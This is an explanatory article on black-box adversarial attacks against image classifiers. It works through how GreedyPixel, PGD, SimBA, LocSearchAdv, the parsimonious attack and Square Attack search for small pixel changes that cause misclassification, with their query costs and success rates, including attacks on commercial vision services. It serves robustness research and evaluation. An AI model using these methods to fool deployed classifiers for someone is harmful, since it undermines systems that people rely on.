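# Black-box attacks on image classifiers by greedy pixel search, and how visible their changes are

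## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "bus". Most are neural networks, and a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture can make them name the wrong class, even when a person sees no difference. Greedy pixel search finds such a change by trial and error. The attacker alters a pixel, runs the classifier on the altered picture, keeps the alteration if the right class's score has fallen relative to the others, and moves on to another pixel. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's outputs, not its internal workings. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent attack of this kind.

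### From pixels to scores

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255, so they range from 0 to 1 and the smallest possible step is 1/255. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using weights learned from labelled pictures, and outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax formula then converts the logits into positive scores that add up to 1, which a commercial service may report as "confidence".

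Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to images with a barely perceptible change that makes a network err. Random noise is much less effective. When the researchers covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that a person could barely read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Changes about a sixteenth as strong, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, show a typical case with a photograph of a robin. VGG-19, an older network, recognised the bird with 98.23% confidence but misclassified it after an attack that changed no colour value by more than 4/255.

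*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072, so an ε of 4/255 raises the total by about 48 times m. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. Real networks are not linear, so this explanation is a hypothesis about them, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks based on it worked on several kinds of network.

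To follow an attack's progress one needs a number that shows how close the classifier is to an error. The usual choice is the margin, the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the other classes. With Z for the logits and r for the right class:

m(x) = Zᵣ(x) − max { Zⱼ(x) : j ≠ r }

The classifier labels picture x correctly when the margin is above zero and incorrectly when it is below zero. Here is an invented example with three classes, where the picture shows a cat.

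| Picture | Cat | Dog | Bus | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | cat |
| After one change | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | cat |
| After several more | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | dog |

Among the wrong classes, only the one with the highest logit affects the margin, so the logit for "bus" doesn't matter here. The attack succeeds if any wrong class wins. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. If a service reports softmax scores instead of logits, the attacker loses little information, because the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of two scores. The original picture scores about 0.71 for cat and 0.26 for dog, which gives the same margin of 1.0.

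### What the attacker can see

The first change in the table lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.7 but leaves the label as "cat". An attacker who can read scores knows that the change helped, while one who can read only labels has learned almost nothing. Researchers therefore classify attacks by what the attacker has access to.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can look inside the target, the model under attack, and compute gradients, which show how slightly increasing any one colour value would change the output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this a very strong assumption and says it is studied mainly to test a system against the worst-case adversary. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse does not follow.

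In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the classifier and read its output. Each run of the classifier on one candidate image is a query. Score-based attacks, including greedy pixel search, use the classifier's numerical scores, while label-only attacks use only the top label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the top label can be enough for an attack to succeed. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and takes small random steps towards the original photograph, rejecting any step after which the classifier gets the label right again. Brendel and colleagues chose this setting because, they argued, deployed systems rarely give out scores. However, two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition, do return confidence scores. Wang and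 colleagues ran GreedyPixel against both, and in the cases they show, it lowered the score for the right class within 400 queries, sometimes to zero.

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use those of a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker owns and treats as a stand-in for the target. This can work because adversarial examples made for one model often also fool other models. Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others with a different number of layers or different training data. The attacker may build the whole example on the surrogate and submit it without querying the target first, or may take only hints from the surrogate and check them against the target's scores, as Wang and colleagues do.

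### How much the attacker may change

With no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a bus. Two limits are common in this literature. The change limit ε is the most that any single colour value may change, but every value in the image may change by up to that amount. The pixel budget k is the maximum number of pixels that may change, and each of those pixels may take any colour.

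The practical effect of the limits depends on the size of the picture. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contains pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers commonly crop them to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture.

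Wang and colleagues set ε at 4/255 on both. A red value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale can then range from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. In their tests with a pixel budget, the comparison attack could change up to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, about 1% of the picture, and 50 on ImageNet, about 0.1%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses similar budgets, mainly 5 to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 100 on ImageNet. Even with budgets this small, there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 pixels out of 1,024, before any choice of colours.

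The two limits allow very different changes. At ε = 4/255 an attacker can shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to four steps each. With k = 10 the attacker can change only 30 values, but can move some of them from one end of the scale to the other, which may leave a few bright dots. Neither limit measures what a person notices, so researchers add similarity measures such as SSIM and LPIPS. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as well defined and as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

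### Following the gradient, or trying and looking

The standard white-box attack under a change limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse on the right class. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each colour value. The attack uses only the sign of each entry and moves the colour value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. With α = 1/255 and ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124. A fifth step would take it to 125, but the projection returns it to 124. Each step also moves the other 3,071 values of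 a CIFAR-10 picture.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

PGD also takes little computation. Each step needs a forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the network, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so a step takes about as much computation as three queries, however many pixels the image has. An attacker who sees only the scores could estimate the same gradient by slightly changing one colour value at a time and querying after each change, but a single step would then take 3,072 queries on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on ImageNet.

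A greedy search does not use the full gradient. The attacker proposes a change, queries the classifier, reads the new margin, and keeps or discards the change. Each query gives one number, whereas a backward pass gives thousands, but that number shows the change's true effect. A gradient only predicts the effect, and the prediction is good for small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* points out that the change is not small when a pixel may take any colour, and the prediction error then depends on how sharply the network's response curves.

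### Measuring robustness

The attack success rate is the share of pictures that an attack gets the classifier to mislabel. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two figures need not add up to 100%, because a classifier mislabels some pictures even without an attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts successes only among the pictures that the classifier first got right. Suppose the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 pictures right and the attack gets it to mislabel 760 of those. The success rate is then 80% and the robust accuracy 19%. Counting the 50 original errors as successes and dividing by all 1,000 pictures would give a success rate of 81%.

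Both figures come from one attack at one setting. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a curve of robust accuracy over a range of ε as more informative than a single point. Even a full curve gives only an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness, since a better attack might find errors that this one missed. NIST notes that defences in this field have a history of passing weak tests and later failing against stronger attacks.

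The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data and keeps making new ones as the network changes. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change to an image that gives the highest loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's weights to minimise that loss.

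In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Recent results on harder pictures are more modest. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled figures for 186 defended models from the public ranking RobustBench. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly labels 93.6% of untouched pictures and 75.28% of pictures attacked at ε = 8/255. The defence also lowers accuracy on untouched pictures. At that setting, the defended CIFAR-10 models score on average 7.6 percentage points lower on them than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

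Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for researchers to attack their own classifiers: to prepare for real adversaries, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. The worst case matters because attackers look for faults that random testing can miss. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. There is less evidence on real adversaries. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector was unsure about. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

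Black-box attacks can also be used to check white-box results. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. PGD then fails even though the classifier is still easy to fool. A search that uses scores does not depend on the gradient, so it may still find the errors. However, Brendel and colleagues warn that randomness inside the model, or a flat region of scores around the picture, can hinder attacks that estimate their direction from scores.

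## How greedy search changes one pixel at a time

GreedyPixel first ranks the pixels using a surrogate model's gradient. It then visits them in that order, making the same kind of decision at each one, until the classifier misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

### One step of the search

Wang and colleagues handle a pixel as follows.

1. Remove any change that an earlier visit made to this pixel, and leave all other pixels as they are.
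2. Make eight candidate pictures, in which the pixel's red, green and blue values each go up or down by ε. Three colours with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
3. Query the classifier on each candidate and compute the eight margins.
4. Take the candidate with the lowest margin. Keep it if that margin is lower than the margin before the visit. Otherwise put the pixel back as it was.

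In symbols, let δ stand for all the changes so far, and δ₋ₚ for the same changes with pixel p cleared. The search picks

v* = the v in {−ε, +ε}³ that gives the lowest m(x + δ₋ₚ + v)

where v acts on pixel p alone. It accepts v* only if m(x + δ₋ₚ + v*) < m(x + δ).

In this invented example, ε = 4/255 and the margin is 0.700. The search has not yet changed the pixel, which has red 120, green 64 and blue 200.

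| Red | Green | Blue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 60 | 196 | 0.691 |
| 116 | 60 | 204 | 0.694 |
| 116 | 68 | 196 | 0.683 |
| 116 | 68 | 204 | 0.686 |
| 124 | 60 | 196 | 0.715 |
| 124 | 60 | 204 | 0.717 |
| 124 | 68 | 196 | 0.706 |
| 124 | 68 | 204 | 0.711 |

The candidate with red down, green up and blue down has the lowest margin, 0.683. This is below 0.700, so the search keeps the candidate and goes to the next pixel. The step lowers the margin by only 0.017, and about 41 steps of that size would bring it from 0.700 to zero. If the lowest of the eight margins had been 0.704, the search would have left the pixel at its original colour.

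When the search returns to a pixel it has changed, the pixel's current setting (116, 68, 196) is one of the eight candidates, so the best of them can't be worse than what the search already has. The original colour (120, 64, 200) is not among the eight. A changed pixel can therefore move to another of the eight settings but never back to its original colour, so the number of changed pixels never falls.

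### From every possible picture to eight queries per pixel

A picture of H by W pixels has 3HW colour values. If each value moves up or down by ε, an attacker looking for the best result would have to choose among 2^(3HW) pictures. For CIFAR-10 that is 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. GreedyPixel needs eight queries per pixel, so a full pass over the picture takes 8HW queries, or 8,192 on CIFAR-10 and 401,408 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

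Greedy search needs fewer tests than exhaustive search because it holds the rest of the picture fixed while it tries changes to one pixel. With eight options per pixel, searching n pixels takes 8n tests, whereas an exhaustive search takes 8^n. However, each test shows only a pixel's effect in the current picture, and the search never tries changing two pixels at once.

If the effects of different pixels on the margin added up, the best setting for each pixel would not depend on the others, and a single pass would find the best of all 2^(3HW) pictures. Real classifiers seem to come fairly close to this for two pixels at a time. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the effect of swapping one changed pixel for another with the sum of the separate effects of removing the old change and adding the new one. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00. But a pass over a CIFAR-10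 picture involves up to 1,024 pixels, and small interactions between pairs can build up.

### Why the search tries only the extremes

GreedyPixel tries only the two ends of the range allowed by the change limit, ε. If ε is 4, for example, it tries 116 and 124 for a red value of 120. Wang and colleagues base this choice on 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly gradient-based attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of the changes in these examples were exactly plus or minus ε. The share would be 22% if the nine whole-number changes from −4 to +4 were equally common.

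The figure for ImageNet was only 42.23%, so most of the changes there were smaller than the limit allowed. These shares also partly reflect how AutoAttack works, because its main component begins with a step of 2ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. That step is long enough to move any colour value to its limit, however little that value matters, so the extremes may not be necessary even though successful examples often use them.

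Moon, An and Song (2019) give a better reason in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, whose attack also uses only plus and minus ε. Within a small enough range, the classifier's output is close to a linear function of the colour values. A linear function on a box always has a minimum at a corner, because moving any value further in the direction that lowers the function keeps lowering it. Moon and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 until it stopped improving and found that most of its changes ended up at plus or minus ε.

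### The choice that a gradient would make

The same linear approximation predicts which of the eight candidates will win. Let g be the gradient of the margin at the pixel, with one entry for each colour, taken with the pixel cleared. The first-order Taylor expansion says that changing the colours by v_R, v_G and v_B changes the margin by about

g_R · v_R + g_G · v_G + g_B · v_B

Each v is either −ε or +ε. Every term is at its lowest when v has the opposite sign to its gradient entry, and it then equals −ε times the size of that entry. So the best candidate lowers every colour with a positive gradient and raises every colour with a negative one, and the margin falls by about

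ε × (|g_R| + |g_G| + |g_B|)

In the example, suppose each increase of 1/255 changes the margin by 0.003 in red, −0.001 in green and 0.0005 in blue. Moving red down, green up and blue down then lowers the margin, and this is the candidate that won. With four steps in each channel, the predicted drop is 4 × 0.0045 = 0.018, against an actual drop of 0.017. The difference comes from curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out.

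The size of the change affects how often the signs pick the true winner. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that, for a single pixel whose colours may move across the whole scale, the prediction is off by at most 3λ/2, where λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel's colours change. When each colour moves by ε, the bound becomes 3λε²/2. At ε = 4/255 this is about 4,000 times smaller than for a move across the whole scale, while the predicted drop is only about 64 times smaller, so the possible error shrinks about 64-fold relative to the drop. When the signs choose wrongly, the true winner beats their choice by at most 3λε². The mistake is most likely in a colour whose gradient is close to zero, where it matters least. All this assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, and many networks have kinks, so the bound is more useful for explaining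 results than for predicting them.

The prediction is much less accurate for changes across the whole scale. The same paper tested all eight extreme colours at single pixels. The gradient's signs picked the best colour in 26–36% of cases on nine defended CIFAR-10 models and in 15–23% on ImageNet. A random guess among the eight would be right 12.5% of the time. On two models trained against attacks that change a few pixels, the signs did no better than chance.

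If the margin were exactly linear, three queries per pixel would be enough, instead of eight. The attacker could raise one colour at a time, see whether the margin went up or down, and combine the three results. Under a small change limit, the other five queries mostly confirm what those three would have shown. The extra queries are more useful when the pixel may take any colour.

### What the search guarantees

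Whatever the surrogate's gradient, the margin never rises from one step to the next, because the search rejects every candidate that fails to lower it. If an attack relies on the surrogate alone, the surrogate's signs raise the target's margin wherever the two models' gradients point in opposite directions, and the attacker does not find out. The search's guarantee requires repeatable scores, because if the target adds noise to its output, a candidate may seem to lower the margin when it does not.

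Keeping only improvements makes the search much more effective. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows this with a simple model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attacker can change 20 at a time, succeeding if at least 10 of those are helpful. A search that ignores which pixels have worked succeeds on at most about one step in 70 million. A search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. In tests on real classifiers, when the paper's own attack accepted every candidate, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures still classified correctly was 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points higher. No other change to the attack had nearly as large an effect.

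One full pass does not always reach a coordinate-wise minimum, a picture whose margin no change at any single pixel can lower. Wang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that it always does, but two pixels with one colour each are enough for a counterexample. The table gives the margin for each combination, where "0" means unchanged. Blank combinations never come up.

| | Pixel 2: − | Pixel 2: 0 | Pixel 2: + |
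|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel 1: −** | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| **Pixel 1: 0** | | 10 | |
| **Pixel 1: +** | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The search starts in the middle, with both pixels unchanged and a margin of 10. At pixel 1, minus would give a margin of 8 and plus a margin of 9, so the search chooses minus. At pixel 2, with pixel 1 now at minus, minus would give 7 and plus 6, so it chooses plus. The pass ends with a margin of 6. But minus was the better choice for pixel 1 only while pixel 2 was unchanged. Switching pixel 1 to plus would now lower the margin to 3, so the picture is not a coordinate-wise minimum.

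A second pass finds the improvement by switching pixel 1 to plus, which lowers the margin to 3. It leaves pixel 2 alone because minus would raise the margin to 5. A third pass tests every pixel against the same picture and changes nothing, so the search has reached a coordinate-wise minimum. The search always reaches one if it has enough queries and does not stop at the first misclassification. Each accepted change lowers the margin, so the search can never return to an earlier picture, and there are only finitely many pictures.

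Moon and colleagues correctly state the corresponding result for their own search, and prove that it is at a local optimum when it stops, since otherwise it would have made another change. But to save queries, their attack makes only one round of additions and removals at each level of detail, so it might not reach a local optimum either.

GreedyPixel often pushes the margin below zero partway through its first pass, so the attack succeeds before local minima become a problem. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues needed 1,997 queries on average, enough for about 250 of the 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, their limit of 20,000 queries covers 2,500 pixels, about 5% of the picture. Local minima matter more for defended classifiers, where Wang and colleagues let the search use all 20,000 queries, or about 2.4 passes on CIFAR-10.

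### A minimum that is not the lowest

Even a genuine coordinate-wise minimum may be far from the best picture. Only the margins with both pixels changed differ from the previous table.

| | Pixel 2: − | Pixel 2: 0 | Pixel 2: + |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel 1: −** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **Pixel 1: 0** | | 10 | |
| **Pixel 1: +** | 6 | 9 | −1 |

The search again sets pixel 1 to minus. At pixel 2, minus now gives 4 and plus gives 7, so it chooses minus. Switching only pixel 1 would then give 6, and switching only pixel 2 would give 7, so the search stays at 4 however many more passes it makes. Switching both pixels would give −1 and make the classifier err, so the search misses an adversarial example that is within the change limit.

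The table is a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' claim that with repeated passes the search "asymptotically approaches the global optimum", meaning the lowest margin of all. Moon and colleagues describe the exact problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. For problems with diminishing returns, where a change never gains more after other changes than before them, a local search always gets at least a third of the best possible value. Moon and colleagues show that attacks on classifiers lack this property. In their example with two inputs, the same change to one input raises the loss by 0.57 or by 1.43, depending on where the other input is. They prove a version of the one-third bound that becomes weaker the more a classifier departs from diminishing returns.

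Nobody can compute the true optimum for a full-sized picture, so researchers judge the minima that greedy search finds by comparing it with other attacks. Moon and colleagues compared it with PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and an adversarially trained network. A purely greedy search reached about the same loss as PGD, and a local search that could also undo its choices did slightly better. On 1,000 pictures, their complete attack succeeded on 48.0%, against 47.2% for PGD with 20 steps.

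Results for GreedyPixel are similar. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on 16.5%, 14.0% and 21.4% of pictures when it took its pixel order from the target's own gradient. AutoAttack succeeded on 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8%, so it must have found a few adversarial examples that GreedyPixel missed. Some of them may use changes smaller than ε, which GreedyPixel cannot make. The greedy search still succeeds almost as often as the best gradient attacks on these networks. That is useful for an attacker with no gradient, but it does not show that either method is close to the true optimum.

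### Does it escape the minima that trap PGD?

Wang and colleagues also argue that GreedyPixel avoids a weakness of PGD by testing candidate changes directly. On a rugged loss surface, they write, the gradient may vanish or lead into a poor local minimum, so that PGD stops improving too early. The two papers they cite for this weakness, from 1994 and 2006, are about training networks, a different problem in which the search is over a network's weights rather than changes to a picture.

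As evidence, Wang and colleagues plot the margin against the number of iterations. GreedyPixel ends at a lower margin than PGD. It reaches that margin fastest when guided by the target's own gradient, more slowly with an adversarially trained surrogate, and most slowly with a random order. They also ran a version that applied the same eight-way test to only the half of the pixels that an earlier attack's selection rule ranks highest. This version levelled off at a higher margin, so the remaining pixels evidently contribute.

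The horizontal axis of this plot counts iterations, which indicate little about how much computation each attack needs. One iteration of PGD takes about as much computation as three queries, while one iteration of GreedyPixel takes eight queries and changes at most one pixel. The final level is more informative, but it has little bearing on whether the attack succeeds. In normal use, the attack stops when the label first changes, which is marked by a dotted line.

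A high final level for PGD is also weak evidence that it is stuck in a local minimum, because the step size can cause the same result. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained networks, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss, which PGD tries to raise, levelled off too low every time. Auto-PGD (APGD), which halves its step when progress stalls and restarts from the best picture so far, reached a higher loss at every number of iterations, using the same kind of gradient. Across 43 defended models, with the margin as the objective, APGD brought average robust accuracy down to 49.46%, while the best version of ordinary PGD reached 50.42%. Ordinary PGD does fall short, but much of the shortfall comes from its fixed step. A comparison of loss curves with APGD would be a fairer test of the claim about local minima.

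The restarts by Mądry and colleagues are also evidence that local optima are not serious traps. The final losses were close together, while the final pictures were about as far apart as random points within the change limit. PGD therefore ends at many different local optima that are almost equally good. They could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and in principle a search without gradients might find one.

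GreedyPixel can also get stuck at a point where no single-pixel change helps, as the second table shows. PGD can sometimes leave such a point because it moves all pixels together and accepts steps that make the attack worse, but it is not guaranteed to. The two methods can fail on different pictures.

The argument is strongest when the gradient is useless. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network with logits so far apart that the softmax score of the right class rounds to 1. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that score. Almost every entry of this gradient came out as exactly zero, so the network looked robust. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, made PGD work much better. A greedy search that reads the logits would avoid this problem, but so would PGD if it followed the gradient of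 the margin, because that gradient does not shrink as the softmax score approaches 1. A black-box attacker who receives only rounded softmax scores would still have the problem. If the service returns 1 for the right class and 0 for all others, the attacker cannot compute the margin or tell the eight candidates apart.

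## Other greedy searches: neighbourhoods, single directions, squares and strokes

GreedyPixel uses eight queries to test a pixel and changes at most that pixel. Most other greedy searches use fewer queries by testing fewer options for each change or by changing many pixels at once. They also differ in how they decide whether to keep a change, and one of the oldest has almost no rule for this.

### Pixels near earlier successes

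Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, first pushed a single random pixel to an extreme value. At their strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 pictures could each change the label, but the new values were far outside the range allowed in a real picture. Their local search, LocSearchAdv, keeps the picture valid by making smaller changes to more pixels. Each round has four steps.

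1. Take a set of candidate pixels, which in the first round is a random 10% of the picture.
2. Push each candidate in turn to a strong test value, with the rest of the picture unchanged, and query the score of the right class.
3. Choose the five pixels whose tests gave the lowest scores, and change all five.
4. Query the new picture and stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise, take the pixels in small squares around those five as the next candidates.

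Step 3 applies a different change from the one tested in step 2. It multiplies each colour value by 1.5, and any result outside the valid range wraps round to the other end. If the range ran from −1 to 1, a value of 0.4 would become 0.6, while 0.8 would become 1.2 and wrap round to −0.8.

The first round takes about 100 queries on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. The squares are ten pixels wide, so each later round takes at most about 500. A changed pixel is excluded from the next 30 rounds, and the search stops after 150 rounds, having changed at most 750 pixels. An ImageNet picture could therefore take almost 80,000 queries. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported seconds per picture instead of queries, so the number of queries their attack actually used is hard to compare with the numbers for later attacks.

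In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of the work, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe each round as an implicit approximation to the gradient. Each test measures one pixel's influence on the score, and the search acts on the five pixels with the largest effects. This wastes queries, because a round may take 500 measurements and discard 495 of them.

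The search also never checks that the five changes help when combined. It tests each pixel alone and with a different change from the one it then makes, so the right class's score can rise from one round to the next, which GreedyPixel's rule prevents. LocSearchAdv still worked well on the networks of its time. On CIFAR-10, it raised one network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63% while changing 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38. On ImageNet, it raised a small VGG network's error rate from 58.27% to 93.59% with about 216 changed pixels, but raised a 19-layer VGG's only from 46.40% to 72.07%. The attack therefore succeeded on about 97%, 85% and 48% of the pictures that the three networks had first classified correctly.

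### One direction, plus or minus

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, an attack that tests one change at a time and keeps or discards it immediately. SimBA picks one colour value of one pixel at random, raises it by a fixed step and queries the classifier. It keeps the change if the correct class's score falls. Otherwise it tries lowering the value by the same step, and if that doesn't reduce the score either, it leaves the value unchanged. It never tries the same colour value twice. In most of the tests the step was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51/255. This is much larger than GreedyPixel's 4/255, but SimBA changes far fewer values.

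Each step takes one or two queries, and the measured average was 1.4 to 1.5. The average would be 1.5 if exactly one sign always helped and it was equally likely to be plus or minus.

SimBA can also add or subtract a pattern that covers the whole picture. Guo and colleagues call each such pattern a direction and require all the directions to be at right angles to one another, so that no step cancels or reinforces an earlier one. The squared lengths of the steps then add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem. After T steps of size ε, the total change δ satisfies

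‖δ‖² ≤ T · ε²

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With ε = 0.2, 400 steps give a length of at most 4. Halving the step allows four times as many steps for the same total length, so an attacker can trade queries for a smaller change.

Guo and colleagues tried patterns made of slow cosine waves, which appear as broad light and dark bands. On an ImageNet network, adding or subtracting a random wave lowered the correct class's score in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for a single colour value. The waves reduced the median number of queries from 944 to 582. However, they succeeded on slightly fewer pictures (97.8% against 98.6%), and in targeted attacks they failed on about 3% of pictures, while single values never failed. The waves had no advantage on CIFAR-10, where a single colour value is a much larger part of the picture. Targeted attacks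 there took an average of 353 queries with waves and 322 with single values.

In SimBA, a later step cannot undo a poor earlier one, because the two are at right angles (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*). This is SimBA's main weakness, and GreedyPixel partly avoids it because it can give a pixel a different colour on a second visit.

SimBA was nevertheless cheap enough to use on a commercial service. Guo and colleagues used it to attack Google Cloud Vision with 50 pictures, counting an attack as successful when all three of the original top labels had disappeared. About 70% of the attacks succeeded within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per picture at the time. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline for black-box attacks.

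### Blocks and diminishing returns

The parsimonious attack by Moon and colleagues can undo its decisions. It starts with a change of −ε to every colour value and divides each colour channel into square blocks. It flips blocks to +ε when that raises the loss, then flips blocks back to −ε if that raises the loss further. It then splits every block into four and repeats these steps on the smaller blocks, starting from the result so far.

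The first blocks are 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 by 32 on ImageNet. Both give an 8 by 8 grid of blocks in each of three colours, or 192 blocks in total. Splitting each block into four gives 768 blocks, and splitting again gives 3,072, when each block on CIFAR-10 is a single colour value. Most attacks end long before the finest level.

Moon and colleagues justify this approach with a property called submodularity, the formal version of diminishing returns. Let F(S) be the loss when the blocks in set S are at +ε and all the others at −ε. The gain from flipping one more block, e, is

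Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S)

F is submodular if Δ(e | A) ≥ Δ(e | B) whenever B contains every block in A and e is in neither set. Radio coverage is an example, since a new mast adds less coverage when others already stand nearby.

If F is submodular and never negative, and adding an item never lowers it, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value possible with a fixed number of items. An attack does not meet the requirement that additions never lower F, because flipping a block can lower the loss. The one-third bound for local search allows such decreases, but it still requires F to be submodular and never negative.

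A neural network's loss is only roughly submodular. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample in which a classifier has two inputs that can each be −1 or +1, and its loss is log(1 + eˢ), where s is their sum. Starting with both inputs at −1, switching one to +1 raises the loss by 0.57, and then switching the other raises it by 1.43. If the loss were submodular, the second gain could not be larger than the first.

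| Inputs | Sum s | Loss | Gain from the last flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −2 | 0.127 | |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.57 |
| +1, +1 | 2 | 2.127 | 1.43 |

The second flip gains more because the loss is almost flat while the classifier is confident and right, and becomes steeper as the classifier starts to fail. If the loss were linear, each flip would gain the same amount whatever came before it, and the condition would hold with equality. A network is close to linear within a small ε, so it should break the condition only slightly. In this example the margin is exactly linear in the inputs, so a search that uses the margin instead of the loss avoids the problem. In a real network, the network's own curvature would still affect this search.

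The parsimonious attack also relies on diminishing returns to save queries. It measures every block's gain once and sorts the blocks by gain. After each flip, it remeasures only the next block on the list. If that block's new gain is still higher than the old gains of all the others, the attack flips it without querying the rest. Suppose blocks A, B and C first show gains of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The attack flips A, remeasures B and finds 0.15. If returns diminish, C can gain no more than its old 0.10, so B is the better choice. On a real network, C's gain might have risen to 0.25, and the attack would then flip the wrong block first. Flipping B would still be an improvement, because the attack has just measured its gain.

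In 2019, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of ImageNet pictures at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), with an average of 722 queries and a median of 237. At ε = 0.01, which is closer to GreedyPixel's 4/255, success fell to 81.3% and the average rose to 2,141 queries. Both tests used an undefended network and allowed up to 10,000 queries.

### Random squares

Square Attack doesn't use the list of gains. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide and sets each colour in each stripe to +ε or −ε at random. At every step it picks a square at a random position, chooses a random sign for each of the three colours, and sets the whole square to those values. It then makes one query and keeps the square only if the margin has fallen. A bad square wastes one query, and a later square can overwrite a poor choice.

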